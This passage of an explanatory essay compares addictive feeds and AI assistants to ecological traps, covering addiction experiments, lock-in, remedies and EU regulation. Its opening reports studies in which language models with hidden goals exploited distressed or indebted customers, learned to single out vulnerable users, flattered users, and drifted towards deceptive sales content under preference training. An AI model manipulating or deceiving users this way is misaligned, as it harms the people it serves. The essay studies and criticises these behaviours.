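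Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or money trouble to promote the goal. Among the nine open models, such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no problem. But the models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

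The customers in that study were invented, but Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from versions of GPT-4o with a hidden objective. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful, so apparent helpfulness was an unreliable cue to good advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 participants in three countries, also found that a model told to manipulate people could change their beliefs and behaviour. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked, so counting them in transcripts is a poor measure of harm.

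In all these later manipulation studies, someone gave the model its goal. None of them shows an assistant learning, from ordinary users' reactions, to single out vulnerable people, which was the most troubling part of Williams and colleagues' result.

### When the system changes what people want

A recommender can gain by changing its users' tastes as well as by adapting to them, if its operator optimises for engagement over a long enough period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that such a system has an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

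Suppose someone clicks on 50% of the cookery posts they see and 30% of the posts about celebrity feuds, but after seeing 20 feud posts they get drawn in and click on 80% of the rest. Over the next 20 posts, cookery would get ten clicks and feuds six, so a system that optimises clicks over 20 posts will show cookery. Over 100 posts, cookery would get 50 clicks and feuds 70. A system that optimises over 100 posts will show feuds, despite getting fewer clicks at first, and so create a taste that the user didn't have before.

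If welfare means getting what one prefers on reflection, a system could avoid being classed as a trap by changing its users' reflective preferences to match what it offers. Researchers who use this measure of welfare have to say whether they mean the preferences people had before they used the service or the ones they have now.

The earlier preferences aren't always the better guide, since people are often glad to have acquired a taste. Carroll and colleagues propose a limit on how far a recommender may move people from a "safe" path, such as how their tastes would have developed without the system's interference. They used simulated users to test methods for estimating such shifts. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that such a limit ignores what users want their own preferences to be. A person trying to learn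 to enjoy opera may welcome a recommender that pushes them a long way, while someone trying to lose interest in gambling may object to even a small push towards it.

Some evidence of changed preferences comes from outside simulations. X's algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in an AI. But a change in preferences doesn't show that the system learned to cause it because it was rewarded for doing so. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) says that most research assumes any manipulation is incidental, and warns that an operator with a political or financial motive could also manipulate users on purpose.

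### Does it pay to trap users?

Unlike the goat hunters, who wanted to eradicate the goats, a company would go bankrupt if it lost all its users. Robertson and colleagues note that people who trap animals for a sustainable harvest avoid depleting the population, and a service that earns money from return visits has a similar reason to keep its users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, well-informed users quit once visits stop being worth it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of complaints.

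Companies also have reasons to look beyond immediate reactions. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They preferred the version with less weight on hearts, which lost only 4% in helpfulness. In simulated dialogues, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that rewarding a chatbot only for getting users to write longer messages made them more distressed and led them to ruminate. Predicted retention improved most when the training balanced many signals, including some for restraint. If real users respond the same way, a company that wants people to return has a commercial reason not to upset them.

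However, this protects users only from harm that makes them leave. A service can profit for years from people who would be somewhat better off without it, just as a fishery can take many fish every year without collapsing.

Competition has the same weakness, because companies will compete to provide the better service only if users can tell which one it is. Otherwise, they will compete on whatever cue users go by. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this by having small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience played by another model, then training the writers on the versions the audience preferred. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. For one model, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7%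 to 4.8%. For the other, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so the effect isn't inevitable.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the one written after training 56% of the time. Nobody in either test had to use the product, though. Real customers who find that a description was false can return the item and shop elsewhere, which would make deception less profitable than it was in the simulation.

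### Crude inference or intent?

If trapping users is often bad for business, the companies that do it may not mean to. Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell, argues this in an interview published as *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025). While she had an eating disorder, she would open Instagram to be entertained and see post after post about food and exercise. Each post was harmless on its own, and moderators would have had no reason to remove it, but together the posts reinforced her obsession.

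Firullo argues that the platform can't distinguish obsession from enjoyment. People engage more with things they are obsessed with than with things they merely like, so the system shows them more of what obsesses them, and they become more obsessed. She calls this a *cursed equilibrium*. In her view, the companies want happy users, because happy users come back, and the harm arises because the algorithms are unsophisticated. She still thinks it irresponsible of the companies to neglect the problem.

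Others think the harm is more than a mistake. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to the article, the jury also determined that YouTube designed its platform to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Both companies have appealed. Users disagree about why chatbots flatter them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some attribute the flattery to a side effect of training and others to a deliberate business decision.

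Part of this dispute comes from confusing the intent to hook people with the intent to harm them. Mike meant to hook his listeners, but there is no sign that he meant to harm them. A company can likewise set out to maximise engagement, and do so carelessly, without wishing anyone ill.

If Firullo is right, feeds are more like asphalt than like Mata Hari goats, because nobody wants the harm. The analogy doesn't depend on this, since the definition of an ecological trap doesn't mention intentions. But even in her account, the feed adapts, unlike asphalt. The system showed her more posts about food each time she lingered on one, whereas asphalt doesn't become more attractive to mayflies each time one lands. The cuckoo is a better comparison, because its eggs became better mimics of the host's eggs without anyone intending it.

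Her claim that the harm comes from a lack of sophistication is more doubtful. It fits the assistant that kept saying goodbye, which had mistaken a feature of well-liked messages for the reason people liked them. But Williams and colleagues' models did harm because they could tell susceptible users from the rest. They were optimising for ratings, so understanding each user better made them better at getting ratings. Better inference would have helped Firullo only if the platform had used it to find out what was good for her.

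A platform could test this by building a model that detects obsessive use and running it in two versions of the feed. In one, the ranking would still maximise engagement but could use the model's output. In the other, the ranking would stop counting obsessive use as a success. If crude inference is the whole problem, users should do better in both versions. If they do better only in the second, the problem is what the platform optimises for.

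## Why do people stay with services they say harm them?

Many people complain about an app one evening and open it again the next morning, so they are not mistaken about it in the way a mayfly is when it takes asphalt for water. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) surveyed about 1,900 American smartphone users, 19% of whom said that their phone made their life worse.

Suppose three students each spend two hours a night on the same app and wake up tired. Owen stays because of an *error*, as he blames his course for the tiredness. Priya stays because of *temptation*. She knows the app is to blame and plans every evening to stop at eleven, but she carries on. Marta also knows, and she could stop, but she stays because of *lock-in*. Her friends make their weekend plans on the app, and she would be left out if she quit. As long as they stay, leaving by herself would be worse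 for her than staying.

Only Owen closely resembles the mayfly. Whether Priya is in a trap depends on whether her choice at eleven or her earlier plan is the better guide to what is good for her, which is the same question as in the dispute over Nadia. Marta isn't in an ecological trap. She would be better off if none of her friends used the app, but she can't choose that.

### How badly people misjudge their use

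Allcott, Gentzkow and Song directly measured one kind of error, people's misjudgment of how much they will use their apps. Participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day. Every three weeks, the researchers told people how much they had recently used these apps, asked them to predict their future use, and offered a small reward for accuracy. People in the control group guessed too low each time, but only by about six minutes a day, or 4%.

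This error is much smaller than the one in the earlier extension of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a user expected to look at 11 posts and looked at 19. The reminders probably helped, and people guessing without them may make larger errors. Even so, a six-minute error is unlikely to explain why most of these people stay on their phones.

Owen's error is different, and a timer wouldn't correct it. He may know that he spends two hours on the app and still have no idea that it makes him tired. To find out, he would have to go without it for a while. The people who spent four weeks off Facebook in 2018 valued it less afterwards, which suggests that some had overestimated its value.

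Users seem more likely to misjudge how a service affects them when it is an AI assistant, because they rarely learn how the same problem would have gone with a different adviser and may mistake flattery for an outside opinion. They can also misjudge the alternative, for instance by expecting strangers to be more judgemental than they are.

People who say a service harms them may still use it partly because they underestimate the harm or overestimate how much they would miss the service. But the more accurately they can describe its effects on them, the less these errors can explain why they stay.

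### Bonuses and limits

To study temptation, Allcott and colleagues ran two experiments on the same participants. In one, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using an app less for a while therefore makes it easier to keep using it less, which economists call *habit formation*.

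Participants correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments, but they hardly acted on this. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting down straight away would have made the paid weeks easier. They cut down by only five minutes a day in that time, about 12% of the reduction that the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. This falls between error and temptation, because they had the right belief but gave it little thought when choosing.

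A habit isn't necessarily bad. Someone who practises the guitar every day also finds it easier to pick up the next day. Habits become a problem when people form a habit of doing something they had planned not to do.

The other experiment tested for this by letting a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the software closed the app. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% set one low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the final survey. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

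Owen would have no reason to pay for a limit, because he thinks his use is fine. Someone who pays for one expects to be tempted by the app later and wants to stop herself from giving in, and by this measure temptation is common.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time people spent on the six apps. They assume that the limits removed temptation entirely, which gives an immediate effect of 22 minutes. The estimate rises to 48 minutes because each day of lower use weakens the habit that drives the next day's use. This figure depends on simplifying assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, although most of the alternatives they tried produced a larger one.

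Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

These numbers may not apply today. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The participants were adult volunteers, and the surveys led them step by step through choosing a limit that matched their ideal use. Most phones have offered limits for years, but few people use them.

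People can also use an app too much and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, most people resemble the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who waste some time on a feed but still gain from it overall. However, the estimates of value hold everyone else's use constant, which is the problem in Marta's case.

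### Wanting to want something else

A *commitment device* is a step someone takes in advance to restrain their later self, such as leaving the phone in another room or giving a friend the password.

Commitment devices are hard to design well. If Priya can't override her limit, she may miss an urgent message, regret the limit and abandon it. If she can override it with one tap, it will hardly restrain her. Making her wait before she can override it is a possible compromise. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait may be enough, because Priya would be deciding about using the app in five minutes rather than immediately. Allcott and colleagues are still analysing how the different delays compare.

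The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the conflict behind such devices in a 1971 essay on freedom of the will. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want to watch another video. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants to resist the craving and feels defeated when he gives in. The willing addict is content with the craving and would want it back if it faded.

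Priya is like the unwilling addict. Another student might spend the same two hours on the same app and find it just as hard to stop, but be glad to spend her evenings this way. A researcher couldn't tell the two students apart from usage records alone, but might be able to by offering them an optional limit. About 42% of the participants said they used their phone the right amount, and some of them may well have had strong habits they were happy with.

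A second-order desire can also be misguided. People hear so often that phones are bad for them that some may feel ashamed of a harmless pleasure and set a limit on it. Paying for a limit is good evidence of an inner conflict, but it doesn't show that the person would be better off using the app less. In the experiment, the bonus improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits had a smaller effect (0.04 SD), which could have been due to chance.

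### When everyone else stays

Marta's problem would remain even if she had perfect self-control. In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues measured how common her situation was among American college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer might select them to receive a real offer based on their answers.

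They then asked students about a month in which every participating student at their university, themselves included, would deactivate. Instead of wanting money for this, users would on average pay $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Students who didn't use the apps would pay even more to have others deactivate, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. It is hard to see why they would pay anything unless other people's use made them worse off.

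The table below follows from Bursztyn and colleagues' averages for TikTok, but it does not appear in their paper. It shows what four weeks are worth to a typical user, compared with four weeks in which nobody at the university uses TikTok.

| | Nobody else uses TikTok | Everyone else uses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| The student stays off TikTok | $0 | −$79 |
| The student uses TikTok | +$39 | −$24 |

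The $39 is what users wanted for leaving when the researchers had also asked the other participating students to leave. The −$79 is calculated from two other figures. If using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to a student, and the student would need $55 to stop, then being the only one without it must be worth −$79.

This student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do. Using it is worth $39 instead of nothing if the others stay off, and reduces the loss from $79 to $24 if they use it. All the students therefore use it, and each ends up $24 worse off than if nobody did. This is a *collective trap*, with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

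A collective trap works by making the alternative worse. Each person who joins leaves fewer people to spend time with elsewhere and more for the others to miss out on. The mayflies' road, by contrast, leaves the creek as good as it was. The collective trap also involves no misleading cue. The student could know all four numbers and still open the app, and TikTok doesn't have to seem any better than it is.

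Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it, instead of by improving the product. They give the example of TikTok preventing people without an account from reading comments.

### How strong is the evidence for lock-in?

Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram and TikTok users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76% mentioned the fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. Among TikTok users, the figures were 40% and 33%, so temptation seems to matter much more there. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, which people value whether or not their friends use them. Users wanted money to give these up even if everyone else did too, so the questions don't make every product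 look like a trap.

The averages make the trap look more common than it is. Only 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, and the typical user would have wanted to be paid about $10 to agree. For TikTok, 60% would have paid, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some of them wanted a month's break more than a permanent ban.

No one went a month without the apps, either. The researchers had promised to consider a mass deactivation if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, but that never happened. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part in the study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more.

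Some users' answers don't fit lock-in, where people stay for fear of missing out. When asked to rank three possibilities, about a third of TikTok users preferred leaving by themselves to everyone leaving or nobody leaving. They could already have left by themselves, but hadn't. The question was hypothetical, so their answers may not reflect what they really wanted. If they do, temptation or habit explains why they stayed better than fear of missing out does.

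Students may also have overestimated how bad it would be to leave on their own. In the 2020 trials, people who left Facebook while most of their friends stayed felt slightly better on average. Those participants were older than the students, and they could have felt better and still missed something important. But if leaving alone is easier than people expect, part of the apparent lock-in comes from that mistaken expectation.

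A false belief about other people can have a similar effect. *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design* (2026) describes teenagers who privately reject the norms on a platform but follow them because they assume their peers support them. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Suppose all of Marta's friends would happily leave the app, but each believes the others love it. If the app would be worthless to each of them without the others, one honest conversation might be enough for them all to leave.

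In the TikTok table, a conversation wouldn't be enough to get students to leave. Each student would still gain $39 by going back even if everyone else left, so any agreement to leave would tend to fail. That figure may be too high, though, because the rest of the world would have kept using TikTok during the imagined month, and the only student with access might have enjoyed being the one who knew about the latest trends. If nobody anywhere used TikTok, a student would gain much less by going back.

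People can also get stuck in a way of behaving after they join. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models users who post a more popular opinion than the one they hold and end up worse off for it. Some of them would gain if everyone could commit to posting what they think.

### What animals learn and whom they follow

The ability to learn from mistakes differs only in degree between people and other animals. A mayfly gets only one chance to breed, but many birds breed for years and can choose differently the next time.

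Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, followed red-necked grebes, a kind of diving bird, on fish ponds in eastern Poland. Farmers stocked some ponds with newly hatched carp and others with year-old fish. In spring, many of the older fish are small enough for adult grebes to eat. By the time the grebe chicks hatch, these fish are too big for the chicks to swallow and have reduced the supply of insects and tadpoles, so many broods die. The grebes appear to like both kinds of pond about equally, which makes the ponds with older fish an equal-preference trap.

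Grebes that had nested on a bad pond moved the next year in 33 of 40 cases, while those on a good pond moved in only 12 of 53. The 33 moves from bad ponds were sensible, as 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before. But the farmers had since changed the stock in many ponds, and 26 of the 33 moves ended on a bad pond again. If the grebes had all stayed put, about half would have been on a good pond.

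The grebes had learned which ponds were bad, but not that a pond's quality changes from year to year or that the fish they saw in spring were a poor guide to conditions in summer. People can make the same mistake with apps. Someone who gives up one feed because it wasted their evenings, then moves to another that works the same way, has learned that the first app was bad for them but not what made it hard to leave.

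Animals can also lead one another into poor habitat. Boström‐Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025), in *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, studied a small damselfish on reefs in Papua New Guinea where starfish had killed much of the coral. Adults normally occupy live coral. Where more than half of the nearby coral was dead, the surviving coral became crowded and some adults moved onto dead coral. Young fish usually avoided dead coral, but on these reefs they settled on it if adults were already there, even with live coral nearby.

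The adults may have made a reasonable choice, since a dead coral with space can be better than a live one full of rivals. The young fish seem to have treated the adults' presence as a sign of good habitat when it was a sign of overcrowding elsewhere. Boström‐Einarsson and colleagues call this a *bandwagon effect*. They don't claim to have found an ecological trap, because they didn't measure how well the young fish survived or bred on each kind of coral.

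People who copy each other run a similar risk. A new student can see that everyone in her hall uses an app, but not that half of them wish they didn't. She has made an error if she joins because she thinks so many people must be enjoying it. But if she joins because the others talk to each other there, she has understood the situation correctly and is locked in. The reef study doesn't settle which of these applies to young fish, because company may be worth something to them even on dead coral.

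Unlike the grebes, which seem to have relied mainly on their own experience, people can warn each other. Someone who has had a bad year with an app can warn friends who have never tried it, and users can leave together. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) studies how leaving spread between people during the partial move of Twitter's users to Bluesky. It also notes that such moves are rare, because people who leave a large platform lose contacts and an audience. Talking to each other can therefore help people leave a service as well as join it, but a newcomer usually has many more visible users to copy than former users to listen to.

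### Telling error, temptation and lock-in apart

Researchers could find out why people stay with a service by offering them three things at different times: accurate information about how the service affects people like them, a month-long ban that applies only to them and that they can't reverse, and the same ban for everyone they know. The table shows the expected response from each kind of user.

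| Offer | Owen (error) | Priya (temptation) | Marta (lock-in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Uses the service less | Changes little | Changes little |
| A ban for them alone | Refuses until he has the information | Accepts, and may pay for it | Refuses unless someone pays her |
| A ban for everyone | Refuses until he has the information | Accepts, but no more eagerly than a ban for her alone | Accepts, and may pay for it |

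Bursztyn and colleagues asked users about everyone leaving the app, including themselves, so someone who simply wanted help to stop might have paid for that. Most users demanded money to leave on their own, which suggests that wanting help to stop was not the main reason for paying, but the study didn't include a ban that they couldn't reverse.

Current evidence suggests that lock-in best explains why people stay on Instagram, at least among students, while temptation better explains why they stay on Facebook. Facebook was the app that participants in the limits experiment most wanted to use less, and staying off it seems to have left people slightly better off on balance. TikTok appears to combine lock-in and temptation. A video feed that people watch alone should depend mostly on temptation, because nobody expects them to be there.

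For AI assistants, error is the most plausible explanation. Users tend to approve of risky conversations until something goes wrong, and people don't usually have to use an assistant because their friends do. This could change at work if employers expect the speed that assistants allow, since an employee who stopped using one would then fall behind. People probably stay with AI companions through both error and temptation. They may not notice their friendships lapsing, or may notice and still find the chatbot easier to talk to. Lock-in is less likely because the conversations are private, although people whose friends all prefer AI companions would have fewer people to call.

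Most of these judgements rest on indirect evidence, and the same person may have more than one reason to stay. One person's use can also give others a reason to stay. Allcott and colleagues suggest that overuse by some people draws in others, who then form habits of their own. If Priya can't stop at eleven, her friends can talk to her at midnight, and Marta misses more by going to bed. An experiment that gave a limit only to Priya would not measure its effect on Marta, so researchers would need to make these offers to whole groups of friends and compare them with other groups.

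## Which remedies does the model suggest, and who may impose them?

Male giant jewel beetles used to try to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were the right shade of brown and had small bumps around the base, so the males took them for large, fertile females and ignored the real ones nearby. The manufacturer later removed the bumps, and the males went back to the females.

Robertson and Blumstein, who retell this case, group the ways to disarm a trap into four strategies. They write only about wildlife, so the last column of the table extends their work.

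| Strategy | Wildlife case | Possible equivalent for feeds and assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Improve outcomes inside the trap | Limiting fishing where penguins feed | Ranking by what users say they value; training assistants not to flatter |
| Reduce access to it | Moving felled logs away from egg-laying beetles | Age limits |
| Make it less attractive | White grids on solar panels | Removing autoplay and endless scroll; enforced breaks |
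| Make the alternatives more attractive | Lamps near the water under a bridge | Help in meeting people; plainer feeds |

Ecologists advise managers to confirm that a trap exists, estimate how much harm it does and identify the cue behind it before choosing a remedy. Research has not yet established that feeds and assistants are traps, so choosing a remedy for them is partly guesswork. Platforms also have reasons to keep the features that hold users' attention, because those features earn money and some users like them. The brewer had no such reason to keep the bumps that attracted male beetles to its bottles.

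### Improving what users get

Young African penguins swim to cold, plankton-rich water, where sardines and anchovies used to be plentiful. Overfishing has removed most of the fish, but the penguins still go there. The South African population has shrunk by 5.6% a year since 1978. Experimental fishing closures improved chick survival and raised the population's growth rate by up to 1% a year, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it. This evidence supports the strategy only indirectly, because the measured benefit was to chicks and the trap affects young birds that have already left the nest.

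This strategy is attractive because it doesn't require anyone in the trap to learn anything. In the earlier example, a user greatly underestimates how moreish a feed is and loses 4 on each visit. If the platform raised the average value of a wanted post from 1.5 to 2, the same user would gain 1 from a visit of the same length, while still misjudging how long it would last.

No ranking tested so far has clearly done this. The five alternative rankings that researchers tried on Facebook, X and Reddit left wellbeing unchanged, although their designers were mostly trying to reduce political hostility. Ranking by users' survey answers is closer to what the strategy requires. Even a prediction that correlates weakly with users' answers (about 0.2 on one platform) is useful when there are many posts to choose from. If a platform uses such a prediction to choose the post with the highest predicted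 rating out of ten, users will on average rate that post about 0.3 standard deviations above a typical one. With perfect predictions, the figure would be about 1.5.

For assistants, removing flattery has the best support, because it left people slightly more satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial. But most people preferred the sycophantic version when they had a choice, so a company that removed flattery might lose users to competitors that didn't.

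Developers could also ask users a month later whether they are glad they followed the assistant's advice, and train it on their answers. These delayed ratings would reveal the break-up messages that users came to regret, but not harm that users never notice. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a month later will still be pleased with the assistant that confirmed it. Developers would therefore also need direct tests for sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked when it released its flattering update.

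An AI assistant might also leave learners better off if it explained concepts before solving problems. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes research on people learning a new programming language. Those who had an AI write or fix their code understood the language less well than those who asked it to explain concepts, though people who ask for explanations may also be keener to learn in the first place.

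### Making a feed easier to leave

Water insects lay eggs on solar panels, as mayflies do on asphalt, because they are attracted to the polarised light these surfaces reflect. Horváth and colleagues (2010) found that adding a white grid, which doesn't polarise light, to the panels almost entirely removed the attraction for three families of insects, without moving the panels. Anti-reflective coatings had a similar but weaker effect. Either remedy would have been hard to find without knowing what attracted the insects.

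A feed might be divided in a similar way. CFG points out that endless scroll and autoplay remove the natural stopping points between items. Restoring these points, for example by ending a page after 20 posts, would make it easier to stop without removing any content. In the earlier example, if stopping points reduced the chance that a post hooks the user from 0.9 to 0.8, the average visit would shorten from 19 posts to 14, turning a loss of 4 into a gain of 1.

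A stopping point probably works much better if people can't easily ignore it. When researchers only told young adults to limit their social media use, most went over the limit, but software that closed apps at a limit people had set themselves did reduce use. The two groups differed in other ways, including whether they had chosen their limits, but the comparison suggests that a reminder people can swipe away will do little.

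In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission says TikTok's screen-time tools don't seem to work because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It suggests that TikTok disable endless scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night) and change its recommender system.

Such a change has helped sea turtles in Florida, where more than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted state advice on lighting, such as using lamps with wavelengths that turtles can't see. Nest counts of green turtles have risen a hundredfold, though other conservation measures also contributed. Robertson and Blumstein add that the local rules vary in how well they work, some have loopholes, and many property owners are hard to persuade.

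### Keeping people out

An endangered bark beetle lays its eggs in logs that loggers leave at felling sites, and the young later die in sawmills. Victorsson and Jonsell (2013) estimated that moving the logs to central stores, away from the adults, would raise the beetles' breeding success by 5% to 23%. Robertson and Blumstein also suggest putting nets over fish ponds to keep out grebes, which otherwise move from one bad pond to another.

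Age limits are the nearest equivalent for social media, but many teenagers get around them. Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers working for the government found that 61% of Australians aged 12 to 15 still access accounts on those platforms. In September 2026 the Australian parliament doubled the maximum fine for platforms that don't comply, to AU$99 million.

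A ban that many people evade may harm those who obey it. The table gives a rough idea of how, using the earlier estimates of what four weeks with or without TikTok are worth to an American student. It is based on the assumption that these amounts change in proportion to the share of other students who use the app.

| Other students who use TikTok | Student who stays off | Student who uses it |
|---|---|---|
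| 100% | −$79 | −$24 |
| 61% | −$48 | +$1 |
| 30% | −$24 | +$20 |
| 0% | $0 | +$39 |

Before a ban, everyone uses the app and loses $24. If a ban reduces the share of users to 61%, those who obey it lose $48, while those who evade it roughly break even. Obeying leaves a student better off than before the ban only once use falls below about 30%. These figures come from American college students, and younger teenagers in Australia may be quite different. But where lock-in is the problem, most of a ban's benefit may depend on how well it is enforced.

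People who lose one app tend to move to others, as those who left Instagram did. The settlement formula implies that removing one of several optimised options makes little difference. A single rule covering feeds, games and chatbots should therefore achieve more than separate rules introduced years apart.

### Giving people somewhere better to go

Street lamps on bridges attract water insects up from the river, and many then lay their eggs on the road, which polarises the lamplight. Egri and colleagues (2017) put other lamps at the base of a bridge. This kept the insects near the water, where they laid their eggs successfully, and did not require changing the road or turning off its lights.

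In the earlier example of five options for a spare hour, adding a plain option also did more than deleting an optimised one. But a new option, such as a club, helps only if people think of it when they choose.

This strategy matters most for people who use AI companions because they have nobody to talk to. They aren't strictly in a trap, but Robertson and Blumstein note that when animals have no alternative, managers may still need to improve the poor habitat or provide a better one. In the trials described earlier, companions left people less lonely than solitary activities did, so taking a companion away from an isolated person could easily make them worse off. It would be safer to arrange human company first.

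Offering people company may not be enough if they expect to dislike it, as many did before talking to a stranger in the five-minute experiments. A single conversation affected whom participants would choose next time, so a service that arranged a first meeting might change more minds than one that only advertised meetings.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest towards regulating addictive design, but its strictest rules are still proposals.

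| Law or ruling | Who it protects | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Users of all ages | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks, including those from their design | In force; preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers of all ages | Users could switch addictive features off | Proposed in November 2026 |
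| EU KIDS Act | Minors | Age limits, and safer design for under-18s | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Australia's age limit | Under-16s | No accounts on major platforms | In force, but widely evaded |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | The woman who sued | $6 million in damages | Under appeal |

The Commission has issued three preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, none of which is final. The first, in February 2026, was against TikTok's design. The second, in July, was against the design of Facebook and Instagram, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in The Next Web that Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion if it doesn't disable autoplay and endless scroll. The third, in November, concerned the "rabbit holes" that TikTok's "For You" feed can create. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes that case but argues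 that real reform will need binding rules rather than quick fixes.

The Commission's case against TikTok also doesn't establish a trap. The Commission says that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Those signs measure heavy use, but ecologists would want to know whether the same people do better elsewhere. The Commission doesn't have to prove that, because its case is that TikTok failed to assess the risks properly and to take reasonable steps against them, which is a much lower standard.

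One reason to act without full proof, according to CFG, is that average effects can stay small while particular groups suffer serious harm. A government that waits for the average effect to grow will act too late. Only the platforms hold the detailed data that would reveal the harm, so CFG wants independent researchers to have a legal right to it. The risk of acting early is that a regulator may remove something harmless, as a conservationist might have done in Montana by driving longspurs out of crop fields where they were breeding well.

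The two proposals go further than the existing law. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the act would allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover and would apply 12 months after entering into force. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to either proposal.

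*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision" under the Act, the kind of decision that consumer law protects. This fits the model closely. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise separate the decision to open an app from the decision to view another post. A design that distorts only the second decision could therefore be unlawful even if the user opened the app freely and bought nothing.

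In the United States, the Los Angeles verdict matters mainly as a precedent. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls the damages insignificant for companies worth trillions of dollars but thinks the decision could influence how they design their products.

### One limit, three kinds of user

Someone can put a white grid on a solar panel without the insects' consent, because any eggs laid on the panel would die. A person, however, can reply that they know what the feed does to them and like it anyway. The closest parallel to this objection in conservation is the risk that a remedy harms other species, which Robertson and Blumstein tell managers to check for before acting. With people, the same rule may help one user and harm another.

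The model of a divided user can show how large this conflict might be. Suppose that a feed closes after ten posts, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 as before. This limit isn't part of Kleinberg and colleagues' paper, but their assumptions are enough to work out its effects on three users:

- Ines never gets hooked and stops when she has had enough.
- Owen thinks a post has a 50% chance of hooking him, but the true figure is 90%.
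- Priya faces the same 90% chance and knows it.

| | Ines | Owen | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
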